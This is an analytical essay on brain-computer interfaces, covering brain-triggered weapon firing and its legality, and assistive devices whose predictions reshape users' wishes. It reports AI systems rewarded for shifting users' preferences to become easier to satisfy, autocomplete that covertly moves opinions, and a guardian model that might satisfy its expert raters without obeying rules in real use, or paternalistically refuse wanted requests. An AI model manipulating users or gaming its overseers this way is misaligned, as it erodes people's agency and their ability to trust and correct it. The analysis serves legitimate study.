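The nearest precedent is a system that helped soldiers find targets but not shoot them. In the late 2000s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began work on the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. Software picked out possible threats from a wide-angle camera, and a soldier wearing an EEG cap viewed the images in quick succession. His brain responded differently to the images that mattered, which helped the system discard false alarms. If his brain responded to something harmless, such as a bush, someone spent a few extra seconds looking at it again.

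Researchers have since tested tasks that come closer to choosing whom to shoot. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) reports that people do well when they only have to spot whether a combatant is in the picture. Telling people apart is harder. In a 2017 US Army study, participants had to engage anyone carrying a gun and spare anyone without one, and the median error rate was 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up.

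Cockpit systems have inferred intent without reading the brain. The Pilot's Associate, a US programme that began in the 1980s, used the tactical situation and the pilot's use of the controls to estimate his plan, such as evading a missile, so that the cockpit could give him relevant information and help. A plan can last for minutes, and a system can help with it without knowing when the pilot decides to fire.

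Most current work on brain control concerns drones. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026) describes a demonstration in Manchester in September 2026, in which a man wearing an EEG headband controlled three small commercial drones with his hands in his pockets. He triggered pre-programmed tasks, which the drones carried out by themselves without him steering. NeuroDoctrine, the company behind the headband, claims 98% accuracy, a delay of under 300 milliseconds and a ratio of more than 500 machines to one operator, but has published no test data for these figures. Its founder estimates that adapting the headband to a new person takes about six hours.

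University groups have published results for simpler tasks. At Arizona State University, one person controlled up to four small robots in 2016. A team at the University of Technology Sydney reached an accuracy of up to 94% with a single four-legged robot in 2023. Even at 94%, six in every hundred commands would be wrong, which may be tolerable for steering a walking robot but not for firing a weapon.

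Governments have mostly announced aims. In February 2026 Alona Barnea, who heads neurotechnology research at Israel's defence ministry, said that her department was working on using the brain to communicate with drones. Her reason, according to The Jerusalem Post, was that a commander should not have to take his hands off his weapon to give an order. DARPA's N3 programme, which began in 2018, listed drone control among the possible uses of a brain interface that needs no surgery, according to ASIS International. A newer DARPA programme, Firefox, aims to show that such an interface could have 100 channels, The Sociable reports. Both DARPA programmes develop ways of recording brain activity, which could be used in a weapon but are not weapons themselves.

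Samso (2026), in *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, finds a persistent gap between controlled demonstrations and lasting military use. Brain signals also compete with simpler ways of giving orders. The Pentagon chose companies to develop voice control for a 2026 drone-swarm trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Like brain signals, spoken orders leave the hands free, and people rarely give one before they have decided to.

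### Koecke's two modes

In an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, Koecke asks whether the law of war would allow a soldier to fire a weapon through a brain-computer interface (BCI). She imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun and a 360-degree camera. A soldier controls the vehicle remotely in one of two ways.

In Mode A, which uses an active brain-computer interface, the soldier moves the camera, finds a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The computer detects the imagined press and fires the weapon.

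In Mode B, which uses a reactive BCI, the computer shows the soldier images of the vehicle's surroundings, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds. The soldier looks for lawful targets. When he spots one, his brain responds 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, and the computer fires when it detects that response. He can disconnect himself from the system at any time, but he gives no separate command for each shot.

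Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A man without a uniform fires a rifle to shoot a wolf that took one of his goats. A platoon of soldiers is nearby, and he looks like an attacker. A soldier using Mode A can hesitate and look around for the wolf. In Mode B, the sight of a man with a rifle may be enough to fire the gun.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review each new weapon or means of warfare and determine whether the law would prohibit its normal or expected use. If so, the state may not use it at all.

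The machine gun itself is not new, so Koecke first has to show that the review applies. She argues that the soldier becomes part of the weapon system. An enemy can fire a captured rifle, but capturing the BCI operator would not let the enemy use the gun, because it works only with the operator's brain. The soldier does not become a weapon himself, since he stays conscious and can disconnect. He remains a combatant with a combatant's duties, but the review also has to examine him as a component of the system.

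The rule of distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at military targets, which means telling fighters from civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Koecke finds that Mode A can satisfy both rules, because the soldier chooses each target as consciously as he would with any other remote weapon. She doubts that Mode B can, because the soldier cannot foresee or control whether his brain will trigger a shot at a given moment.

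To settle the matter she turns to meaningful human control, which she treats as a test of whether a soldier can apply these two rules, not as a separate legal requirement. She adopts the view that he must be on the loop. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik has compared accounts of this standard and drawn three elements from them, which Koecke applies to Mode B:

| Element | What the soldier needs | Koecke's finding for Mode B |
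|---|---|---|
| Awareness | To understand the mission, the BCI, and the situations in which his own responses go wrong | Possible, after enough testing |
| Choice of weapon | To judge when the system is suitable and leave it off otherwise | Possible |
| Control in context | To adjust limits, such as the number of targets in a given time, and to supervise and abort an attack | He can adjust the limits but cannot abort a shot |

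Mode B fails on the last point because the gun fires before the soldier can object, so it cannot meet the condition for a veto set out earlier. Koecke concludes that without a veto the soldier cannot predictably obey the rules on distinction and proportionality, and that Mode B is therefore unlawful from the start.

Koecke seems to approve Mode A too quickly. A soldier may well imagine pressing the button while he is still deciding whether to fire, as Noland Arbaugh might imagine a chess move while still considering it. The decoder will also sometimes detect an imagined press when there was none. Koecke argues against Mode B partly from the duty to take feasible precautions, but that duty also counts against Mode A, since most soldiers could easily press a real button. An army would have to explain what the BCI adds. It might free the soldier's hands, but so would spoken commands.

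### Does proportionality need an inner debate?

Gregor Noll, another legal scholar, rejects Mode B on broader grounds. According to Koecke, Noll thinks a soldier can judge proportionality only by debating with himself, which takes language and reason. On this view, nobody has applied the law if the soldier's brain response fires the gun without that debate.

Koecke agrees with Noll only in part. Soldiers in the heat of combat do not put their reasons into words either, and the official commentary on the treaty describes proportionality as a matter of common sense and good faith. She accepts that a person might estimate proportionality without conscious thought, but objects that he still could not guide, predict or veto the result. She returns to Noll's argument when she explains that the veto matters because it gives the soldier a last chance to reason about what he is about to do.

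Many ordinary snap decisions would fail Noll's standard, including some that seem lawful, such as returning fire at a sniper in an empty field. But Koecke may concede too much. To judge proportionality, someone has to know what the attack would achieve and who else it might hurt. A brain response to a man with a rifle carries information about the man and the rifle, but probably not about whether there is a school behind him or whether killing him would affect the battle. Planners could consider those things beforehand, but they would then be the ones making the judgement, and they would be making it for an area or a mission instead of a single shot.

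### Does the brain respond before the soldier is aware?

Koecke says that the brain responds to a target before the soldier is aware of it, and she argues from this that he cannot intervene. For the claim about timing, she cites mostly legal, ethical and engineering papers rather than experiments that measured when awareness occurs.

The neuroscience is much less settled. Reactive BCIs often use a brain wave that appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a person sees an image. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have proposed that this wave is a sign that the person has become conscious of the image. Their critics link the wave to later processing, such as preparing to report the image, and think awareness begins earlier, at around 200 milliseconds. On either view, the soldier may already be aware of the man with the rifle when the gun fires. A decoder that relied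 on earlier brain activity might still fire the gun before the soldier was aware of him, though it would probably make more mistakes.

Koecke's conclusion does not depend on the claim about awareness. A soldier who has consciously seen a gunman has not yet decided to shoot him, and the soldier cannot decide and send a stop signal in the few milliseconds before the weapon fires. Even if Mode B never fires before the soldier is aware of the gunman, it still acts early in the sense used here, because it fires before the soldier has decided to shoot.

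The brain response is also a poor sign of what the soldier would decide, because similar waves follow many things that matter to the viewer. A child who runs into the road may matter to him a great deal because he does not want to hit her.

### What a delay would cost

Engineers could restore the veto by delaying the shot long enough for the soldier to respond. Suppose, as before, that he takes 0.3 seconds to notice what is in an image, 0.3 to decide and 0.5 to send a command through the BCI, and that pressing a real button takes him 0.2 seconds. The image can serve as the warning, so the delay starts when it appears.

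| Design | Earliest shot after the image appears | If the soldier does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mode B | 0.4 seconds | The gun fires |
| Mode B, with time for a veto through the BCI | 1.1 seconds | The gun fires |
| Mode A | 1.1 seconds | The gun stays silent |
| Mode B, with time for a veto by button | 0.8 seconds | The gun fires |
| An ordinary firing button | 0.8 seconds | The gun stays silent |

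A delay long enough for a veto therefore removes the whole advantage in speed, whatever the exact figures. Vetoing a shot and ordering one both require the soldier to notice, decide and send a signal, so if the two signals are equally fast, the delayed gun fires no sooner than a gun that waits for an order. Its default is also worse, because it will shoot someone if the soldier is too distracted to veto.

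The one exception would arise if the decoder accepted weaker evidence for stopping than for firing, as it could for the arm. If stopping through the BCI then took 0.2 seconds, the delayed Mode B would fire after 0.8 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds sooner than Mode A but no sooner than with an ordinary button.

The stream of images makes a veto even harder. During a delay of 1.1 seconds, the soldier would see between two and five more images, any of which could trigger another shot. A simple "stop" would not tell the computer which shot he meant, and a soldier who was still thinking about the man with the rifle would not be looking properly at the images that followed. His freedom to disconnect is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because at three images a second, about three more could trigger the gun before his command took effect.

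An army could keep much of the benefit by having the computer use the brain response only to turn the camera towards whatever caught the soldier's attention and hold the picture there while he decided. He would find targets faster, as in DARPA's threat-warning system, but would still have to give the order to fire.

### Could testing replace the veto?

Some scholars think that human control during a weapon's design and testing can be enough. Mode B would be tested in a simulator, where the soldier's brain would respond to the images. Afterwards he would look at each situation again and say what he would have done. If his brain responses nearly always matched his answers, the army could argue that the responses were a reliable guide to his judgement.

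The error rates in the 2017 study are far too high for that. Suppose a soldier using Mode B sees 1,000 people, of whom 10 are lawful targets, and his brain responds wrongly to 5% of each group. The gun would fire at 9 or 10 of the targets and at about 50 people who are not lawful targets. At an error rate of 12%, it would fire at about 119 such people. A better decoder would reduce these numbers, but testers would need about 3,000 consecutive civilians without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. They would also have to repeat the test with tired and frightened soldiers, whose brains may respond differently.

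Another weakness of the proposed test is that the soldier's second look may be as mistaken as his first response. If the picture does not show the wolf, he will still approve the shot on reflection, and the test will record a success.

Koecke rejects testing on legal grounds. The treaty requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions. She argues that a test before deployment cannot fulfill a duty that continues throughout an operation, and that a better precaution is always available because the same soldier could decide consciously. A fully autonomous weapon might one day outperform the soldier it replaces, but she considers it impossible for the unconscious responses used in Mode B to comply with the law better than the soldier's conscious decisions.

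That last claim is plausible, but people under fire also make bad conscious decisions, out of anger or a wish for revenge. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how the same soldiers perform in both modes. If Mode B did better at some narrow task, her argument from precautions would be weaker for that task, although the soldier would still have no veto.

Koecke also acknowledges that one could apply the duty of precaution to particular attacks instead of to the weapon itself. An army could then lawfully develop and buy a Mode B gun, but would have to take constant care in using it. This reading could matter for a gun that shoots only at incoming drones, where a false response might waste ammunition without endangering anyone. Her conclusion is most convincing for the case she describes, a machine gun that fires at people.

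### The argument from the pace of combat

The main argument for Mode B is that war is getting faster and humans have to keep up. If an army gave up half a second on every shot, its soldiers might die. Koecke has two replies. First, combat speeds up for both sides, and a prohibition would also apply to both, so neither would fall behind. Second, armies set the pace of combat through the weapons they choose, so an army that makes fighting faster by adopting Mode B cannot then cite that speed as its reason for needing Mode B.

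The first reply assumes that both sides obey the law. A soldier whose enemy uses Mode B anyway is at a real disadvantage, though the same is true of every rule of war. The law does not generally release one side from protecting civilians because the other has stopped doing so. The second reply works against an army that starts the race but less well against one that is only trying to catch up, so the answer to that army has to rest mainly on the first reply.

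Neither reply raises the simpler objection that Mode B is not particularly fast. Koecke writes that the brain reacts to a target much faster than any computer could, but image-recognition software can label a picture in tens of milliseconds. An army that cared only about speed would leave the soldier out. He contributes his understanding of what he sees, but Mode B fires before he has had time to use most of it.

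### Authority given in advance

If a soldier cannot decide in time, perhaps a commander could decide beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that act too fast, or too slowly, for people to supervise. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments she would refuse if she could no longer speak for herself.

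A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would run the system in simulation, slowing down the fast operations so that people could examine each decision. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the missions and conditions covered, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The commander would sign it and take responsibility for what the system did within the directive's terms. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She argues only that a justified autonomous weapon ought to have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

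This is standing consent to a class of actions, and as usual with such consent, the person giving it does not know the circumstances in which it will be used. Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a poor record, because patients' conditions change and few conversations cover what eventually happens. War is at least as hard to foresee. She notes that a detailed plan for the battle of Goose Green, in the Falklands War, nearly led the British forces to disaster. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what the commander authorised. But she leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to satisfy the law.

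Devitt also requires that the commander have full information. A commander who received only part of the facts has not really made the decision, just as a patient whose doctors misled her has not validly consented. Devitt admits that the analogy is imperfect, because a commander does not put his own body at risk, but she answers that he risks moral injury, the lasting distress of having been responsible for something terrible. Moral injury is a serious harm, but the analogy remains imperfect because the patient accepts risks to herself, whereas the commander accepts them on behalf of civilians who have not consented.

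Devitt's proposal concerns autonomous machines, and it fits Mode B even less well. A directive can restrict a machine to firing only at vehicles, or only inside a certain valley, but it cannot control what a soldier's brain responds to. He could sincerely sign a promise to shoot only lawful targets, and his brain might still respond to the man who shot the wolf. A directive could limit where and when the gun was switched on, which would help with Kwik's second element, the choice of weapon, but it would not give the soldier a veto.

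It could also make clear that the commander, not the soldier, is accountable for a wrongful shot. Otherwise the soldier may become what Devitt, borrowing researcher Madeleine Elish's term, calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system he could not control. The shot may not even count as his act under the view of action set out earlier.

### What the rules cover

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with weapons that fire on a brain response, but the general law of war applies to both. Distinction and proportionality bind every state as customary law. The duty to review new weapons is less clearly customary, though Koecke says it arguably is. If she is wrong, the duty binds only the states that have ratified Additional Protocol I, where it appears as Article 36, and neither the United States nor Israel has done so.

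The United States has its own policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09. The original 2012 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The US government prefers "judgment" to "control" because it thinks a person can control a weapon without exercising judgment. A US delegation once told the UN talks that an operator who only presses a button by reflex, to approve strikes that a machine recommends, exercises little judgment, if any; a soldier in Mode B does not press a button at all.

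By that reasoning Mode B would breach the directive, provided the directive applies to it, which is less clear. The 2023 version, which Devitt quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". If the soldier's brain response counts as an intervention, he intervenes in every shot and Mode B is not an autonomous weapon. But if an intervention has to be deliberate, he never intervenes, and Mode B is autonomous. The definition was evidently not written with brain responses in mind, though the requirement of human judgment also extends to semi-autonomous weapons and so might cover Mode B either way.

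The UN talks have a similar gap. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains that a group of government experts was mandated to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without prejudging what kind. During the group's March session, the number of states that wanted to start negotiations on its draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. A UN transcript records that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The group left the next mandate to a review conference in November, where Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urged states to begin negotiating a treaty.

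These talks concern weapons that choose their own targets. In Mode B a human brain does much of the choosing, so a state could claim that the talks don't cover its gun, and even that the gun keeps a human involved. NeuroDoctrine already makes a milder version of this argument for its headband, saying that fully autonomous systems cannot be trusted with weapons. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that disarmament forums have barely discussed neurotechnology, and they expect it to complicate the experts' debate about how much human control is enough.

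Delegations have disagreed about how to describe that control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records one delegation's view that states should prohibit any system that does not allow meaningful human control, or a context-dependent version of it. Such wording could cover Mode B, but only if the definition of an autonomous weapon included it. Drafters could ensure this by specifying that a brain response counts as human intervention only if the person produced it in order to fire. Mode B would then be an autonomous weapon, subject to whatever limits states agree on for such weapons. Even states that oppose a ban on autonomous weapons could accept the clause, since it determines only which weapons the rules cover.

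## When prediction changes what the person wants

A gun in Mode B acts on a soldier's response to a single image, but an assistive arm may act on the same woman's predicted wishes every morning for years, long enough that its predictions could change what she wants.

Suppose engineers reward the arm for bringing the drink she wants. Its score can rise because it predicts her better or because she becomes easier to predict. Left to herself, she has coffee on 50% of mornings, tea on 30% and water on 20%. The arm always offers coffee. Because getting anything else takes effort, each month she switches a fifth of her remaining tea and water mornings to coffee.

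| | Coffee | Tea | Water | Arm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| After 3 months | 74% | 15% | 10% | 74% |
| After 6 months | 87% | 8% | 5% | 87% |
| After 12 months | 97% | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The arm still follows the rule it started with, so all of the improvement comes from the change in her.

Whether training would favour this rule depends on the period over which reward is measured. A rival arm that reads her brain signals, gets 70% of drinks right and leaves her habits alone would easily outscore the coffee arm in the first month, but the coffee arm averages 81% over the whole year. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same incentive in systems that choose what people see online. If training rewards long-term results, the system has a direct incentive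 to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy, even if nobody intends the shift.

Engineers could look for the effect by keeping an old copy of the predictor and testing it on the user's new choices. If the old copy's accuracy rises, the user has become more predictable.

### The argument that serving intent depletes agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that advanced AI systems will tend to do what the coffee arm does. They are mainly concerned with superhuman AI. Many researchers define a safe AI system as one that does what people intend, but people's intentions have causes, and the system can become one of them. Simple intentions are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a system that optimises for satisfying people's intentions will come to simplify those intentions. They consider this result necessary,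 which seems too strong, since even in the coffee example it depends on how much the arm influences its user and how far into the future its reward extends.

They also argue that people would not notice, because a person can feel in control without being in control. She cannot tell from that feeling where her intentions came from, so she could still have it while her options disappeared.

To illustrate the argument, researchers simulated a person choosing 10,000 times among four options with equal average rewards. Random outside influences changed how much she valued each option, but she kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI system that recommended the option it predicted she valued most, and each recommendation slightly raised that option's value to her. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ended up choosing a single option almost every time.

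Random influences mostly cancel out, which probably explains part of the result. After 10,000 equal pushes in random directions, the typical net movement is about 100 pushes. A steady push 1/200 as large adds up to the equivalent of 50 of the larger pushes over the same 10,000 steps. The simulation shows that a small, consistent influence can matter a great deal, but the researchers built that influence into the model, so the result is not evidence that real systems have it.

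Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should protect agency as a separate goal. They define agency as the future availability of options that contribute to a person's well-being. The system would choose the action *a* with the highest total of

expected approval of *a* + *K*(*a*)

where, for one person,

*K*(*a*) = Σ *U*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the value of goal *i* after the action, including her ability to achieve it. *U*ᵢ is 1 if the action leaves that goal at least as valuable as before, and a penalty factor otherwise.

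Suppose coffee, tea and water are worth 5, 3 and 2 to her, a total of 10, and a change to the arm would make them worth 8, 2 and 1. The plain total rises to 11, but with a penalty factor of 0.5 on the values that fell, *K* is 8 + 1 + 0.5 = 9.5, so the change counts against her agency. However, the penalty disappears when she loses an option completely, which is the case Mitelut and colleagues introduced it to prevent. If the change made coffee worth 11 and the other two worth nothing, *K* would be 11, because any factor multiplied by zero is zero. Subtracting an amount for each loss in value would fix this.

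Someone would still have to decide what each option is worth. Mitelut and colleagues accept that predicting every effect on everyone's future options may be impossible, and suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That might help identify an AI system that suppressed people's opinions, but it would not help a person who gradually lost the option of having tea.

### When a changed preference is still her own

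People constantly revise their aims because of friends, teachers, books and advertising, and are often glad they did. If outside influence alone removed control, nobody would ever have had any. Mitelut and colleagues themselves regard openness to persuasion as normal for humans. Choosing from fewer options is not necessarily a loss, since a woman who tries three drinks and settles on coffee may have found what she likes.

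They do consider the related objection that people reasonably give up some freedoms for a safer and more predictable life. They answer by asking who could make that choice for humanity, and whether it could ever be safe to hand nearly all control to AI. These are good questions about a whole society handing over power, but they don't show that anything is wrong when one person comes to prefer coffee.

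One way to separate acceptable influence from loss of control is to compare the change in what a person wants with what would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could treat the shifts users would undergo without its interference as safe. This comparison helps detect the system's influence, but is less useful for judging whether that influence is acceptable. If the woman asked her arm to help her cut down on coffee, she would welcome the resulting change even though the arm helped cause it.

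Her approval matters more, but the arm may have influenced that too, so it also matters that she knows how the arm affects her choices and can still reverse the change. For a month, the arm could offer the three drinks in random order and make each equally easy to get. If tea returned to 30% of mornings, she had probably been putting up with coffee to save effort. If tea stayed near 2%, her tastes or habits would have changed, and there would be more reason to accept her view.

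Some changes are hard to reverse even when the person welcomes them. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe an Australian woman with epilepsy who came to regard a seizure-prediction implant as part of herself. When the company that made it collapsed, she had to have it removed, which she described as "taking away a part of me". She had endorsed the device's influence on her but could not control whether it continued.

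### How users and decoders adapt to each other

Brain-computer interface (BCI) training depends on users becoming easier to predict. With practice, their brain activity becomes more focused and consistent, according to *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025). Engineers also update the decoder to fit the user, so the user and the decoder learn at the same time. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) calls this a "two-learner problem". In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, researchers used mutual learning to prepare two users with tetraplegia for an international BCI competition.

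The user and the decoder can also disrupt each other's learning. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that fully retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional updates let her develop skill much as she would with a fixed decoder. Models suggest that the combined system can become unstable if the two learn at badly matched speeds. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows theoretically that, under its assumptions, constant adaptation cannot outperform the best possible fixed decoder used by someone who has learned to use it optimally.

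This kind of predictability comes from the user learning to express her intentions more clearly. The training task usually sets her goal, so a better score is not evidence that she wants anything different.

It can still be hard to tell whether the person or the decoder changed. *From Neurons to Conversation* notes that improvements may come from the user's neural control, an updated decoder or stronger assumptions in the software. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, discusses an experiment in which people controlled an interface with muscle signals while the decoder adapted to them. The researchers' method recovered how the person and decoder behaved together, but in general it could not uniquely identify how the person was adapting, because different accounts of her learning could fit the same data. Holding the decoder fixed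 for some sessions would help, because any change during those sessions would have to come from the person or the recording.

### Suggestions that change opinions

Writing experiments provide better evidence about what people want to say. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education while an AI system suggested phrases in favour of it. Afterwards, they were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone do not explain the effect.

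The second experiment covered topics such as fracking and the death penalty. The researchers had recorded participants' views weeks earlier, and those views again moved towards the AI's. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

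In the first experiment, the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. That comparison is weaker than the main one because these people chose to refuse, so they may already have differed from the control group. The researchers also measured only short-term effects.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media, either alone or with an AI system that was for or against it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in the text people wrote themselves by 1.65. If a topic would otherwise have appeared 20% of the time, these factors would raise that to about 50% and 29%.

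Some of this link could run the other way, since someone already writing about addiction will probably get suggestions about addiction. But the two AI systems also led people towards different topics, which is harder to explain that way.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions. One writer said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", but did not mind because they could always take the text back. Another began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they had no say in which ideas the system suggested.

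Other kinds of AI output can have similar effects. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,004 people in which AI summaries moved readers' attitudes and policy support towards the position the summaries presented. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the system disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. The influence need not be harmful. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that AI recommendations could strengthen or reverse people's stereotyped choices, depending on the recommendations' own bias.

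These experiments support one step in the coffee example, that suggestions can change what people choose or believe. They do not test the whole loop, because the researchers generally gave the AI a fixed bias instead of letting it follow each person's most likely choice for months. A closer test would randomly assign users to see the device's prediction either before or after they had chosen, then compare their choices several months later. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, already writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI.

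### A device with duties to its user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that BCIs with advanced AI have fiduciary duties, like those of a doctor or lawyer. The law imposes such duties when one party has power over another who cannot easily check how the first party uses it. BCI users are in that position because they cannot see how a device interprets their brain signals.

The duty of loyalty would forbid the device from putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's, so a coffee company could not pay to have its drink offered first. The duty of care would require thorough testing, monitoring and support for the user's own decisions, while confidentiality would limit who could see the user's brain data. Loyalty alone would not prevent the drift towards coffee, because the drift can happen without benefiting a third party. The duty of care might prevent it, since it includes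 watching for long-term effects on the user.

To enforce these duties, a base model would decode the signals and propose actions, and a separate guardian model would check each proposal and block or redirect any that broke the rules. Experts would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it might learn to satisfy the experts without following the rules in real use. It could also become paternalistic and refuse, for the user's own good, something she wanted. They suggest that it should usually warn her or offer an alternative instead. For example, the system might tell her that this was her fourth coffee but still have the robotic arm bring it.

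They also propose a rule for the signals that the early arm uses. A device that detects its user preparing a movement may become more sensitive, so that it responds better once she consciously intends to move. But it may not start the movement from preconscious signals alone. Under this rule, the woman's arm would lose its 300-millisecond head start, though it might respond faster after she decided.

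### Checking the rule from outside

Making the arm more sensitive to commands is not fully separate from starting an action, because a more sensitive arm is more likely to start by mistake. Suppose the arm checks for a command ten times a second and starts when the command signal is four standard deviations above its average noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and the checks are independent, the arm will start by mistake about once every 53 minutes. If it lowers the threshold to two standard deviations whenever it detects preparation, and the woman spends two seconds preparing a reach she never decides to make, the arm has a 37% chance of starting anyway.

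The rule needs a numerical limit, such as no more than one start in every 100 occasions when she prepares but gives no command. Without one, an engineer could say that this arm obeys the rule because it always waits for something that looks like a command, even though her preparation would often set it off.

Outside inspectors could test that limit without seeing the software. They would ask users to prepare a reach and then hold still, and count how often the arm moved. About 300 trials in which the arm never moved would be reasonable evidence that the rate was below 1%. But users in this test have decided not to move, so the results would be weaker evidence about mornings when the woman has not made up her mind. Inspectors would also have to repeat the test whenever the decoder was retrained.

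With access to the software, they could replace the command signal with resting noise, leave the preparatory signal in place and see whether the arm started. This works only if the two signals can be separated, which is hard when the same neurons carry both, as in Aflalo and colleagues' recordings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest proving mathematically that a system cannot break certain rules. Such a proof could show that the arm never moves until its software registers a command, but not that the woman has decided to move it whenever the software registers one.

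Another of their safeguards has the device regularly check whether the preparatory signals it decodes match what the user then consciously does. But if, as in the coffee example, the arm makes the predicted action easier and the user goes along with it, the match will improve even if the decoder does not. So the check needs to include times when the arm records its prediction but gives no extra help, much as the computer in the button duel sometimes left the light green.

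An arm that passed all these tests could still influence her choices. If it predicts that she will want coffee and becomes more sensitive only to that request, coffee will take less effort to ask for than tea. Inspectors could measure how strong a signal each drink requires, and engineers could make the arm equally sensitive to all three, though this would make it somewhat slower.
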